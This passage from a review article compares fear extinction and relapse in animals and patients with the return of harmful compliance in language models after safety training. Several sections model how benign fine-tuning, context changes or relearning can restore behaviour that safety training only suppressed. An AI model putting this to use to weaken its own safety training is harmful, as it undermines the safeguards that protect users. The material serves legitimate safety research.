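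Anderson and colleagues also report that skin conductance and startle, the two most common bodily measures, often conflict. In one drug trial, people who took MDMA before extinction showed little fear in their skin conductance the next day, but startled as much as people who had taken a placebo. With only one measure, a researcher's conclusion about the drug would have depended on which one they chose.

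Even with a single measure, the result can depend on the calculation. Many laboratories use an "extinction retention index", which expresses fear at the final test as a percentage of fear at some earlier point. If a volunteer's response to the threat cue exceeds the response to the safe cue by 1.0 unit at the end of conditioning, 0.5 at the start of extinction and 0.25 at the final test, the index is 25% relative to the end of conditioning and 50% relative to the start of extinction. An earlier review, which Anderson and colleagues cite, found 16 versions of the index in 37 studies. The review also applied these versions to the same data and found that many of the resulting scores correlated only weakly.

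Researchers who study language models have a similar choice of baseline. They can compare a model's harmful compliance rate after benign fine-tuning with the rate before safety training, the rate just after it, or the rate in a copy that never had the behaviour. Unless they choose in advance, they can make the same result look like a small relapse or a large one.

The review also found that the original studies rarely dealt with confounding variables. Some tested renewal before spontaneous recovery in part of their sample, which may have distorted the result for spontaneous recovery. The reviewers did not register their plan in advance, and they could not rule out that journals had published mostly positive findings.

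### Renewal and reinstatement in people

*The effect of gradual extinction training* tested renewal because it seemed a more reliable way to bring fear back. The clearest example of renewal comes from a task without shocks, in *Stress enhances the consolidation of extinction memory in a predictive learning task*. Participants learned which items would be followed by stomach trouble, then learned in a second context that some of these items had become harmless. When tested later, they predicted stomach trouble for these items much more often in the original context than in the second. This shows renewal of a prediction rather than of fear, since participants had no reason to be afraid.

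Whether fear appears to return depends on the measure, and no single measure always detects it. *Beyond Extinction* found renewal after ordinary extinction in startle and in expectancy ratings but not in skin conductance, although its authors had expected to replicate a standard result there. In Albayrak and colleagues' experiment on spontaneous recovery, by contrast, skin conductance did show extinction and the return of fear.

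A change of context can also affect people for reasons unrelated to extinction. *Contextual Change After Fear Acquisition Affects Conditioned Responding* changed the context right after conditioning, before extinction began, and this alone strongly affected responses to the cues and the speed of extinction. Some apparent renewal may therefore be a reaction to the change itself, a possibility that Bouton and Ricker had checked in rats.

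Work on human reinstatement started later, and *A review on human reinstatement studies* (2014) describes a field only about ten years old. Many researchers were already using reinstatement to judge treatments before anyone had established when it reliably occurs. *Impact of a reminder/extinction procedure on threat-conditioned pupil size* found reinstatement, with usable data from 66 people for pupil size and 68 for skin conductance. Fear of both threat cues increased between the last extinction trial and the first trial after the unannounced shocks. Albayrak and colleagues, with a sample of about the same size, found no reliable difference between threat and safe cues at that stage.

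People can also work out whether a shock is possible. In *Effects of verbal instructions and physical threat removal prior to extinction training*, researchers tested volunteers a day after extinction, with or without reattaching the shock electrode. Reattaching it affected startle far more than which cue the volunteers saw. It did not increase startle to the threat cue in particular, so it seems to have made people generally more apprehensive. A little fear of the threat cue returned even without the electrode, when no shock was possible.

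### Brain recordings of extinction memories

Renewal implies that an extinction memory is tied to the place where it formed. Pacheco-Estefan, Bouyeure and colleagues (2025) looked for this link directly in *Representational dynamics during extinction of fear memories in the human brain*. Their 49 participants had epilepsy and already had electrodes in their brains for treatment, so the researchers could record from deep regions that scalp sensors cannot easily reach.

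The patients saw pictures of three electrical appliances. During conditioning, a fearful face and a loud scream followed two of them. During extinction, the scream followed only one of these two, and in the final test it followed none. Each picture appeared over a background video, and every phase used a new set of four videos, which makes this an ABC design.

The researchers compared the patterns of electrical brain activity recorded each time a video appeared. If a brain region represents context, two showings of the same video should produce more similar patterns than showings of two different videos. While the picture and the video were on screen together, the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in flexible control, showed this effect during extinction but not during conditioning. The hippocampus did distinguish the videos during conditioning, but only before the picture appeared.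 These results fit the idea from animal research that context becomes important to a cue's meaning only when an expected outcome fails to occur.

The researchers then asked whether context-specific extinction made the old memory more likely to return. In the final test, they measured how much more closely activity in the lateral temporal cortex, which processes what things look like, resembled activity during conditioning than activity during extinction. For the appliance that had become safe, the resemblance to conditioning was greater in patients whose prefrontal activity had been more specific to each video during extinction (correlation 0.57).

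That correlation rests on only 16 patients. It was also one of six that the researchers calculated, for three appliances and two brain regions. The other five were not significant, and this one (*p* = 0.024) would not be either after a standard correction for six tests. More importantly, the patients did not report that their fear had returned. In the final test, they rated the extinguished appliance about as safe as the one that had never been dangerous. The study therefore links context to the return of a pattern of brain activity, but it does not show that fear returned.

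In a separate analysis, patients tended to rate the extinguished appliance as safer on trials when their brain activity looked more like it had during extinction. Nikolai Axmacher, who coordinated the research at Ruhr University Bochum, suggests in Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Extinguishes Fear Memories* that the brain stores extinction much as it stores a unique event, so a patient may regard the safe situation as an exception.

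### Relapse after exposure therapy

Patients in exposure therapy may face what they fear in reality or only in imagination. Therapists usually offer exposure as part of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which also tries to change patients' beliefs. Most published relapse rates are for CBT as a whole, so they are only indirect evidence about relapse after exposure alone.

Two reviews that pooled earlier studies found rather different relapse rates. Levy, O'Bryan and Tolin (2021) found an overall rate of 14% in 17 articles with 337 patients. Lorimer, Kellett and colleagues (2020), in *Predictors of relapse and recurrence following cognitive behavioural therapy for anxiety-related disorders*, found an average of 23.8% in nine studies with 532 patients. The rates in individual studies ranged from 13% to 42%, and follow-up lasted one to 14 years.

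The definition of relapse accounts for part of the difference. Some studies in Lorimer and colleagues' review counted patients as relapsed when a clinician rated them as more than "borderline ill", usually with additional criteria. Others required that the patient meet the full diagnosis again, and one tested statistically whether the patient's score had changed by more than measurement error. Levy and colleagues found lower rates in studies that required a full diagnosis, as expected, because a person can become much more anxious without meeting every criterion for a disorder.

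In Lorimer and colleagues' review, studies with longer follow-up did not find more relapse, even though their patients had more time to relapse. In social anxiety disorder, one study found that 13% of patients had relapsed after a year, and another found the same percentage after a median of eight years. The first used the statistical test to identify relapse and the second required a diagnosis, so the second study's stricter definition may have offset its longer follow-up. Only three of the nine studies reported that no patient had more therapy during follow-up. In the other six, further therapy may also have prevented some relapses.

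Relapse may also depend on the disorder. Lorimer and colleagues found the highest rates in obsessive-compulsive disorder, at 35% within one year and 42% within two. Both figures come from the same group of patients, and the average of 23.8% includes both, so it is probably too high. Levy and colleagues found no significant difference between diagnoses, but with about 20 patients per article they could easily have missed one.

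Most trials of CBT for anxiety do not report relapse. Lorimer and colleagues describe a review of 69 randomised trials, only six of which gave a relapse rate. The rest mostly reported average symptom scores at follow-up, which can stay the same while some patients relapse and others continue to improve.

Relapse rates also leave out everyone who did not recover. *Remission in CBT for adult anxiety disorders* (2018) combined 100 articles and found that 51% of patients reached remission, meaning they no longer had significant symptoms. If these averages applied to a single group of 100 patients, 49 would not recover, and between 7 and 12 of the 51 who did would later relapse. Steggles and colleagues add that many people refuse exposure therapy or drop out of it. So most patients who remain ill do so because treatment did not work well enough, rather than because a successfully treated fear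 came back.

Six of the eight studies that examined residual symptoms found that patients who still had some at the end of treatment were more likely to relapse. But when Lorimer and colleagues combined five of the studies, the correlation of 0.35 was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from −0.21 to 0.74. If the link is real, some relapses may come from incomplete extinction, and explaining them would not require a hidden memory that returns at full strength.

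### How well laboratory results predict relapse

Carpenter, Pinaire and Hofmann (2019), in *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment*, present the case for using laboratory experiments as a model of clinical treatment. Extinction resembles exposure therapy, and the forms of return also have counterparts in patients. A patient who has learned to speak calmly in a therapist's office may become afraid again at work (renewal), after several months without giving a talk (spontaneous recovery), or after an audience laughs (reinstatement). *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* reports that exposure therapy is less effective after a change of context, which is some clinical evidence for renewal.

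Anderson and colleagues found that people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) usually show more spontaneous recovery than people without it. One study compared combat veterans, some with PTSD and some without, with their identical twins, who had not been in combat. Fear returned only in the veterans with PTSD. Since their twins had the same genes but showed no return of fear, the veterans had probably acquired the problem rather than inherited it.

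The evidence is much weaker for other anxiety disorders, where Anderson and colleagues found little difference between patients and healthy people. Steggles and colleagues describe a 2025 meta-analysis in which anxious patients responded more strongly to both the threat cue and the safe cue in every phase of the experiments. That suggests general arousal more than a specific failure to retain extinction.

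Evidence is mixed on whether the laboratory test predicts which patients will do badly after therapy. In obsessive-compulsive disorder, patients who retained extinction better in the laboratory also benefited more from CBT. In people with a fear of spiders, one study found that neither ratings nor brain scans during the recovery test predicted the outcome of exposure therapy, while another found that the outcome was related to expectancy ratings but not to skin conductance or startle. Most of this work concerns how much patients improve rather than whether they later relapse.

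D-cycloserine, a drug that strengthens extinction in rodents, has not reduced the return of fear in human experiments. Anderson and colleagues say it has also failed in clinical trials, and they take the matching results as a promising sign for the laboratory method. But Carpenter and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of individual patients' data in which the drug slightly improved the results of exposure therapy. If that benefit is real, the laboratory experiments failed to predict it.

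Carpenter and colleagues also point out that many clinical fears do not begin the way laboratory fears do. Depending on the study, only 18% to 57.5% of people with a specific phobia can recall a frightening event that caused it. Others may have learned the fear from watching someone else or from what they were told. Experimenters tend to use neutral images such as coloured lamps, whereas a social occasion carries some real risk of embarrassment.

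Laboratory return of fear and clinical relapse also differ in scale. In Albayrak and colleagues' experiment, the fear that returned overnight faded again within one session, after a few more presentations without shock. A patient counts as relapsed only if the symptoms become clinically significant again. Laboratory return can therefore be common while relapse affects a minority of those who recover, and a brief return of fear need not lead to relapse if the patient keeps facing the situation. The human experiments are better evidence that extinguished fears can return than of who will relapse or when. Similarly, in a language model, a harmful answer in one unusual context is much weaker evidence of relapse than a lasting rise in harmful compliance across many contexts.

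## Mathematical models of extinction and their predictions for neural networks

Experiments show that an extinguished response can return, but they seldom show how much of the original learning remains after extinction. Mathematical models quantify this. They also allow a stricter comparison between animals and neural networks, because researchers can check whether both learn according to the same equation.

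### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In 1972 Rescorla and Wagner proposed that an animal learns from a trial only to the extent that the outcome surprises it. Their rule gives the change in a cue's strength after one trial:

Δ*V* = *αβ*(*λ* − Σ*V*)

Here *V* is the strength of the association between the cue and the outcome, and Δ*V* is the change in it. The cue's salience, *α*, is how noticeable it is, and *β* depends on the outcome. Their product sets the speed of learning. The outcome, *λ*, is 1 if a shock occurs and 0 if it does not. Σ*V* is the total associative strength of all the cues present and represents how strongly the animal expects the shock. The part in brackets is therefore the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the animal expected.

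Cues that are present together compete because they all contribute to one prediction. If a light already predicts the shock perfectly, a tone that accompanies the light gains no strength, because there is no prediction error left to learn from. Psychologists call this blocking. Earlier theories could not explain blocking because they held that a cue gains strength whenever a shock accompanies it.

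Suppose a tone has a strength of 1 and *αβ* is 0.2. On the first trial without shock, the error is 0 − 1 = −1, so the tone's strength falls by 0.2 to 0.8. It falls to 0.64 and 0.51 on the next two trials, and after 20 trials it is about 0.01. Each trial removes a fifth of what is left, and the model contains no other trace of the earlier learning. For a cue on its own, the rule therefore predicts that extinction erases the learning, and that relearning would take as long as learning did the first time.

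### The context as a second cue

In *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones argue that the Rescorla-Wagner rule can explain the return of fear, though many researchers have concluded that it cannot. They reason that a rat hears a tone while also seeing, smelling and standing in the chamber, and Rescorla and Wagner's original paper already treated this context as a cue.

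Suppose that the tone with a strength of 1 now goes through extinction in Context B, which is new to the rat and as salient as the tone. On every trial, the tone and the context lose the same amount:

| Trials without shock | Tone | Context B | Response in Context B | Response in another new context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.68 | −0.32 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
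| 3 | 0.61 | −0.39 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Many | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Learning stops when the two strengths cancel out, because the rat then expects no shock and receives none. Context B has become inhibitory, meaning it signals safety. According to *The Role of the Lateral Habenula in Inhibitory Learning from Reward Omission*, strengths can be negative only because the prediction is a sum, since the strength of a cue that always appears alone can't fall below zero. The fear seems to have gone in Context B, but half of the association remains and produces fear anywhere else.

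How much remains depends on salience and on the number of contexts. A tone three times as salient as the context would take three quarters of the loss and end at 0.25. If the tone at 0.5 goes through extinction again in a third context, the tone and the new context each lose 0.25, which leaves the tone at 0.25. A fourth context would leave it at 0.125. Varying the context should therefore make extinction last longer, and researchers have tested this prediction in animals and patients.

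The same arithmetic explains why some forms of renewal are stronger than others. Suppose that conditioning leaves the tone at 0.8 and the conditioning chamber, Context A, at 0.2. Extinction in B then leaves the tone at 0.4. The response is 0.4 in a third chamber (ABC) and 0.6 back in A (ABA), where the chamber adds 0.2. If extinction takes place in A instead, the two cues start from a total of 1 and lose 0.5 each. The tone ends at 0.3, which is also the response in B (AAB). This matches the finding that AAB renewal is less dependable than ABA renewal.

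The example leaves out the time between trials, when the rat sits in the chamber with no tone and no shock. Under the original rule, a context at −0.5 makes the prediction negative, so the absence of a shock is a positive error and the context's strength moves back towards zero. The tone could then lose more strength on the next trial, and with enough time in the chamber extinction would erase the fear after all. Paskewitz and colleagues prevent this by not letting the prediction fall below zero, so an inhibitory cue on its own produces no error and keeps its strength. An experiment by Zimmer-Hart and Rescorla supports this change, because a safety signal that animals had met many times on its own afterwards reduced their fear as much as one they had not met this way.

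A more serious problem is that an inhibitory context should reduce fear of every threat. Researchers check for this with a summation test, described in *A Rescorla-Wagner drift-diffusion model of conditioning and timing*. They present the supposed inhibitor together with a different feared cue and see whether the response is weaker than to that cue alone. In a similar test by Charles and colleagues, the extinction chamber did not pass, because a click frightened rats as much there as elsewhere. Paskewitz and colleagues cite another experiment that did find an inhibitory context. *SSCC TD*, a paper on a related model, states that the strength of the context undeniably contributes to renewal but cannot explain every case.

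To account for the remaining cases, the revised models can include an extra cue that is present only when the tone and Context B occur together. If all three cues are equally salient, the tone ends with a strength of 0.67 and the other two with −0.33 each. The rat has then learned partly that Context B is safe and partly that the tone is safe there. However, the combination of tone and Context A also gains strength during conditioning, so the model wrongly predicts that rats will fear the tone less as soon as they leave the chamber where they learned the fear.

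### Protection from extinction

In the worked example, the context preserved half of the tone's strength by becoming inhibitory during extinction. A cue that is inhibitory from the start preserves more. Suppose a light has always signalled safety and has a strength of −1. When the tone and the light appear together, the rat expects no shock. Because no shock comes, the tone will still have a strength of 1 after a thousand trials. This is called protection from extinction. The rat is calm throughout, so its behaviour does not show that the tone has kept its full strength.

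Paskewitz and colleagues suggest that in exposure therapy, the room and perhaps even the therapist could act as safety signals of this kind. A system prompt that tells a language model to refuse harmful requests could play a similar role if the training examples include it. If the prompt already makes the model refuse, its answers contain little error, so training will do little to change how it responds without the prompt.

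Feared cues also lose less strength when several of them go through extinction in the same place. Suppose two cues of strength 1 appear separately, in mixed order, in one new context. The context takes part of the loss on every trial, whichever cue is present, and ends at −0.67. Each cue therefore keeps 0.67, instead of the 0.5 it would keep if it were the only cue. With nine such cues, each would keep 0.9. Safety training covers a very large number of harmful requests, often in the same chat format. If the requests shared only that format, the rule would predict that training hides nearly all of the original behaviour and removes very little. They probably share other features too, which would take some of the loss.

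To remove more of the fear, an experimenter can present the two cues at the same time. Their strengths then add up to more than the context can cancel, so fear reappears, and further trials reduce each cue's strength to 0.44. This procedure reduces the later return of fear in rats. However, the rule also predicts that three cues together will work better than two, and in an experiment they worked less well.

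### Time, new shocks and relearning

Under the basic rule, strengths don't change while the animal is away, so the rule cannot produce spontaneous recovery. Letting all strengths fade at the same rate does not help, because a tone at 0.5 and a context at −0.5 would still cancel out as they shrank. Weight decay, a common technique in machine learning, likewise shrinks all of a network's weights towards zero, whether they are positive or negative.

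Paskewitz and colleagues therefore let only negative strengths fade. In their simulations, these lose 0.2% at each time step. After 1,000 steps, a context that started with a strength of −0.5 would be at about −0.07, and the response to the tone would have risen from 0 to 0.43. An experiment by Hendersen supports the asymmetry. Animals feared a danger cue just as much after 35 days as after one day, but a safety signal reduced the fear less after the longer delay.

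If spontaneous recovery comes from a fading safety signal, a delay should make little difference to an animal tested outside the extinction context, where that signal is absent. Paskewitz and colleagues present this prediction as new and believe nobody has tested it. However, Rosas and Bouton's taste-aversion experiment seems to count against it, because a delay and a change of place had additive effects. The model also cannot explain why, of two cues extinguished at different times in the same rat, the one extinguished earlier recovers more. Both cues are tested in the same context, so the fading of its safety signal should affect them equally. Paskewitz and colleagues suggest splitting each cue's strength into a stable positive part and a negative part that fades, but they have not yet fully worked this out.

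The model explains reinstatement without any addition. When shocks occur in the extinction context without the tone, the context gains strength. With a learning rate of 0.2, two shocks raise the context's strength from −0.5 to −0.1, so the response to the tone rises from 0 to 0.4, although the tone's own strength hasn't changed. In the model, shocks in a different chamber have no such effect, which matches the finding that they do not reinstate fear.

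The model accounts less well for rapid reacquisition, which it predicts only outside the extinction context, where relearning starts from a total of 0.5 instead of 0. Inside that context, the total starts from 0, as it does for a new cue in a new place. One pairing raises both totals to 0.4, so the model predicts that an animal relearns there no faster than one learning for the first time.

### Latent causes

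In the models described so far, the learner adjusts a single set of associations. In latent-cause models, the learner first decides whether a trial comes from a familiar situation or a new one. A latent cause is a hidden situation that makes some events more likely than others. For example, a rat might separate a period in which tones are followed by shocks from one in which they are not. Each trial then changes only the rat's beliefs about the situation it thinks it is in.

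Bayes' rule gives the probability that the old situation still holds after a tone without a shock:

P(old | no shock) = P(old) × P(no shock | old) ÷ [P(old) × P(no shock | old) + P(new) × P(no shock | new)]

Suppose that the rat starts out 90% sure that nothing has changed. In the old situation, a tone goes without a shock only 5% of the time, while in a new one this happens 95% of the time. After one tone without a shock, the probability that the rat is still in the old situation is (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95), or 32%, so the rat thinks it is probably in a new one. If the situation stays the same for the next trial and there is again no shock, the probability of the new situation rises to 98%. From then on, the rat learns that the new situation is safe, and its memory of the old one stays intact.

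The result is different if only half of the tones brought shocks during conditioning. A tone without a shock then has a probability of 50% in the old situation, so the old situation is still 83% likely after the first such trial. The rat attributes the missing shock to the old situation and lowers its estimate of the danger there, which is true unlearning. A gradual change can therefore alter the old memory, which an abrupt change would protect. Gershman and colleagues tested gradual extinction in rats based on this idea.

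Their original model could not explain their own results. Song, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference*, repaired it by adding several assumptions, the most important of which concerns time. A situation has more weight the more trials it has explained and the more recent those trials are. This weight never falls below 0.1, and a new situation has a weight of 0.2. Soon after extinction, the safe situation has much more weight than the others. After a month, both old situations are close to the minimum, so each starts with a probability of about 25%. The rat again thinks it quite possible that it is in danger, and its fear returns. A shock without the tone has a similar effect, because shocks are typical of the dangerous situation.

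Song and colleagues also assumed that animals give more weight to recent trials, settle on the most probable explanation between sessions, and tend to repeat their last response. When they removed any one of the assumptions, the model no longer matched the experiment. But they had chosen the assumptions and adjusted the parameters to match the experiment, and the model still reproduced only the order of the three groups of rats, not their actual levels of freezing. It therefore needs a test on new data.

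### Fits to human data

People vary widely in how they respond to extinction. In *Human Inductive Biases for Aversive Continual Learning* (2023), Pisupati, Berwian and colleagues trained 44 people online to expect a scream after one of two faces. Some people seemed to average old and new experience, some to discard the old, and some to store the two separately. Fear returned in the last group. The researchers reproduced all three patterns with latent-cause models that made different assumptions about change. They set the parameters by hand, so the results show that the models can produce such behaviour, but not that people learn in this way.

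In a larger study, *Selective maintenance of negative memories as a mechanism of spontaneous recovery*, Berwian, Pisupati and colleagues fitted models to the individual answers of 213 people who had learned that a scream followed a picture of a moon half of the time. After extinction and a separate task of about 15 minutes, 127 of them again expected a scream after the moon. Their expectation had risen by more than ten percentage points, with no similar rise for the safe picture.

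The researchers compared seven latent-cause models, and two fitted best. In the decay model, all situations lose weight at the same rate. In the "selective maintenance" model, situations that involve screams lose weight more slowly, perhaps because people keep going over bad memories. Suppose a safe situation and one with screams start with equal weight, and at each step the safe one keeps 90% of its weight and the other keeps 95%. After 20 steps, the safe situation has 12% of its original weight and the frightening one has 36%, so the frightening one has about three times as much influence.

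Across the whole sample, selective maintenance fitted significantly better than simple decay, and it was the only model to reproduce both the average size of the recovery and the speed of relearning. But the simpler decay model was the better choice for 151 of the 213 people. In 45 of the other 62, the expectation of a scream had recovered. Even with parameters fitted to each person, the selective maintenance model predicted recovery in only about half of those who showed it. Berwian and colleagues conclude that different people's fears may return for different reasons. They also note that their data cannot distinguish selective maintenance from the fading of inhibition that Paskewitz and colleagues proposed. The fit therefore supports the idea that bad memories have an advantage over time, but it does not show whether people store them as separate situations.

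### A form of attention that follows the rule

A language model can learn from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. It does this through attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier parts of the text. In linear attention, a cheaper variant of the usual kind, the model condenses what it has read into a table of associations and updates the table as it reads on. Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, shows that in one version, called DeltaNet, the update is the Rescorla-Wagner rule:

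new table = old table + *β* × key × (value − prediction)

The key, a list of numbers, is the cue, and the value, another list, is the outcome. The prediction is what the old table gives for that key. This is the same equation except that the outcome is a list instead of a single number, and results derived from it hold for both versions.

Extinction in DeltaNet looks like erasure, as the rule predicts for a cue presented alone. When Qiao paired a key with an outcome and then presented it without the outcome, the response fell by 97%. One new pairing then raised the response only 1.06 times as much as it did for a fresh key, so the earlier learning gave almost no advantage. Qiao also proves that the response cannot recover on its own in a single table if everything presented afterwards is unrelated to the extinguished key.

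The proof does not cover networks with several layers, so Qiao trained 60 small models in 20 settings, including other forms of attention for comparison. In an early test, two-layer DeltaNet models seemed to recover 8% of the original response. Most of this disappeared after two corrections. The first compared the extinguished key with one the model had never seen, because the models tended to give the outcome for any key. The second limited the test to positions in the text that training had covered. With both corrections, the largest average recovery in any setting was 0.29%.

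These experiments do not rule out renewal, because they did not include a context as a second cue. If every key also contained a feature for the context, the equation would give the same result as in the worked example, and half the association would survive. But DeltaNet lets predictions fall below zero, so presenting the context alone with no outcome would gradually remove the inhibition.

The equation describes what happens within a prompt, while the weights stay fixed, so it does not directly describe safety fine-tuning, which changes the weights. The closest everyday case is a user who gives a model several examples of a pattern and then several counterexamples in the same conversation. Softmax attention, the ordinary form of attention, does not correspond exactly to any of the learning rules that Qiao considers. The trained models were tiny, with one or two layers, and worked on artificial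 tasks.

### Predictions for a fine-tuned network

Developers train a model's weights by gradient descent, which changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error. In a single-layer network that sums its inputs and is trained on squared error, this gives the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Language models have many layers, and training also changes the features those layers compute, so the rule can only suggest what to look for in them.

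In the relapse comparison, a cue's strength can represent the model's tendency to comply with a kind of request, with a target of 1 in pretraining and 0 in safety fine-tuning. This partly avoids the difficulty of defining the "outcome" in pretraining, since the equation needs only a target. If the chat format becomes inhibitory during safety training, it corresponds to Context B and should suppress harmful answers that the model would still give in another format.

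The rule also suggests how benign fine-tuning could restore harmful compliance. If a model wrongly refuses some harmless requests, and benign fine-tuning trains it to answer them in the same chat format, the format inhibits compliance less. The model then becomes more likely to comply with harmful requests, much as shocks without the tone bring back the fear of the tone. If the model already answers every harmless request as the trainer wants, there is no error and nothing changes. Benign data should therefore do more damage when it corrects many unnecessary refusals.

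The models differ in their predictions for harmful compliance after safety fine-tuning:

| Model | What safety fine-tuning leaves of the old behaviour | New context, same weights | Further training on unrelated data | Relearning | What should make suppression last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescorla-Wagner, request alone | Almost nothing | No return | No return | As slow as the first time | More training |
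| Rescorla-Wagner with context | About half, or more if many requests share one context | Return | Return only if the training weakens the inhibition of the context | Faster outside the safety-training context | Many different contexts |
| Fading inhibition | The same as with context | Return | Return in the original context, if inhibition fades faster than the old behaviour | Faster once inhibition has faded | Many different contexts |
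| Latent causes | Nearly everything, if the change was abrupt | Return if the prompt looks more like pretraining text than safety data | Return as the safety data becomes less recent | Very fast, because the model only has to recognise the old situation | A gradual change from old to new answers |

The last two rows require more of a network than the others. Ordinary training has no built-in process that makes inhibition fade faster or explicitly sorts examples into situations. A large network might learn to separate situations anyway, since pretraining text comes from many kinds of source, but this would have to be shown. All four models describe classical conditioning, so none covers resurgence, the form of return that most resembles safety training.

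Some neuroscientists doubt that networks preserve suppressed behaviour as animals do. Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe (2025), in *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments*, note that animals suppress an extinguished behaviour instead of unlearning it, and quickly resume it when the reward comes back. They list this among several features of animal learning that are "not easily reconciled" with how artificial networks train and behave. Gradient descent is slow, needs many repetitions and is prone to catastrophic forgetting, whereas animals often change their behaviour suddenly after a few trials.

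The argument is more convincing about sudden changes than about suppression, because the slow, error-correcting rule in the worked example is a simple case of gradient descent, and it hides half of an association without removing it. Durstewitz and colleagues make their claim in a perspective article that draws on existing research, so it is best read as a prediction that experiments on relearning in trained networks can test.

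Fast relearning in such an experiment would refute complete erasure, but it would not prove that training had added a separate, inhibitory memory. In *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases*, a simulated network with no inhibitory memory relearned an extinguished association faster than it learned to connect the same cue with a new outcome. Extinction had reduced the network's expectation of the original outcome almost to zero, but not the responses of its individual neurons, so it had less to relearn. Despite this result, the paper's discussion states that the model's form of unlearning does not allow faster relearning. A language model could likewise refuse every harmful request in a test while its weights still favoured compliance slightly more than those of a model that had never learned to comply.

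## Fine-tuning experiments in which suppressed behaviour returns

Decades before anyone fine-tuned a chatbot, researchers found that artificial networks can recover learning they have lost through ordinary forgetting, not extinction. The return of a behaviour after fine-tuning is therefore only weak evidence that safety training had suppressed it the way extinction suppresses fear. Stronger evidence requires a comparison with a network that never had the behaviour, and few experiments make that comparison.

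### Relearning in small networks

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, taught a small network 100 associations between random strings of ten zeros and ones. Once it knew them all, they taught it five new associations without rehearsing the old ones, which damaged its memory of them. They then retrained it on 50 of the original 100. Early in retraining, the other 50 improved almost as much as the retrained ones. The result was much the same when they retrained only 10 and tested the other 90.

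Because the strings were random, knowing one association doesn't help in guessing another. But each association depends on many weights that also contribute to other associations. Learning the five new associations pushed the weights away from their old values, and retraining on part of the old set pushed them back, which also improved performance on the rest of that set.

For a network with a single layer, Hinton and Plaut calculated how large this benefit should be. If every input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a small step of retraining on one association improves another by, on average, a quarter as much as retraining on that other association directly. These effects add up. With 50 associations in the retraining set, an association outside the set initially improves by this fraction of the improvement in one inside it:

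(50 × 0.25) / (1 + 49 × 0.25) = 0.94

The benefit shrinks as retraining continues. Each connection in their network had a slow weight and a fast weight that decayed, much like the scheme in the neuroscientist's post on alignment, but the analysis applies equally to ordinary weights. *Free-Lunch Learning* (2007) later turned the effect into a standard measurement. A network learns two sets of associations and partly forgets both. The researcher measures the error on the first set before and after retraining the network on the second, and any fall in that error is the "free lunch".

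Lost performance may return without retraining on the old material. Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, trained a network on task A, damaged its performance by training it on task B, and then trained it on an unrelated task C. In 241 of 380 runs (63%), performance on A improved after the first pass through C, but after the fifth pass fewer than half of the runs were still better. When the researchers disturbed the weights at random instead of training on B, 65% of runs improved at first, and the share stayed above half for all 50 passes.

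Harvey and Stone explain the effect geometrically, treating the network's weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. In such a space, unrelated directions are nearly always close to right angles to each other. A step from the solution for B towards the solution for C therefore partly undoes the earlier move from A to B. The simple version of this argument predicts improvement in almost every run. The observed effect was weaker, possibly because real training does not move the weights in straight lines.

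Commercial language models follow the same order of tasks, with pretraining as A, safety fine-tuning as B and benign fine-tuning as C. Some harmful compliance could therefore return for a while just because benign training moves the weights away from where safety training left them. However, Harvey and Stone counted how many runs improved, not how much they improved.

*Knowledge Swapping via Learning and Unlearning* (2025) reports a similar return in a larger image model. Training the model to forget selected classes of images sharply reduced its accuracy on them, and training it on new classes afterwards raised that accuracy again. The proposed explanation is that the new training changed the network's early layers, so the changes that forgetting had made in later layers stopped working.

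### Recovery before the old data return

A language model with frozen weights cannot show spontaneous recovery, so the nearest equivalent is recovery while the model trains on something else. Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) found this kind of recovery in *Reawakening knowledge*. They fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on 100 news articles. They went through the articles five times in the same order, taking ten training steps on each before moving to the next.

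During the second cycle, the model's error on the first article rose as it trained on the articles that followed. This is ordinary forgetting. But the error peaked around the 60th article and then fell, although the first article had not come up again. By the time it did, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten. The researchers measure this with a recovery score:

recovery score = (peak error − error just before the article returns) / (peak error − error just after the model last trained on it)

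If the error is 1.0 just after training, peaks at 3.0 and has fallen to 1.8 when the article returns, the score is 60%.

The effect disappeared when the researchers shuffled the articles in each cycle. It was stronger in larger models and increased sharply between 160 million and 410 million weights. It also appeared, more weakly, in large models that had no pretraining. Yang and colleagues found some evidence that articles close together in the sequence come to have similar representations in the model. Training on one article then helps the model with the articles on both sides of it, including the one it will see next.

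The recovery thus depends on a repeated schedule, whereas Pavlov's dogs salivated again after a single break. Bumblebees and hummingbirds, which time their visits to the return of nectar, might be a better biological match. A company that fine-tunes a model once on its customer records creates no such schedule, so this result gives little reason to expect harmful compliance to come back in the same way. A developer who alternated between safety data and other data on a fixed schedule might have more reason to check for it.

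### How much safety benign fine-tuning removes

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a language model's safety training. In that work, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat gave more harmful answers on average after training on Alpaca or Dolly, two public datasets of general instructions and answers, as Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues recount in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). Researchers have since tried to establish how large and reliable the effect is.

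Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on each of these collections for five epochs (full passes through the data). They repeated every run with five random seeds, which set the chance elements of training, and then gave the models 440 harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Harmful compliance rose substantially in every case, but the amount varied. The largest gap between seeds appeared after four epochs, when the same model, trained on the same data and settings, complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another. A researcher who ran each condition only once could mistake a gap of this size for an effect of the data or of a safety method.

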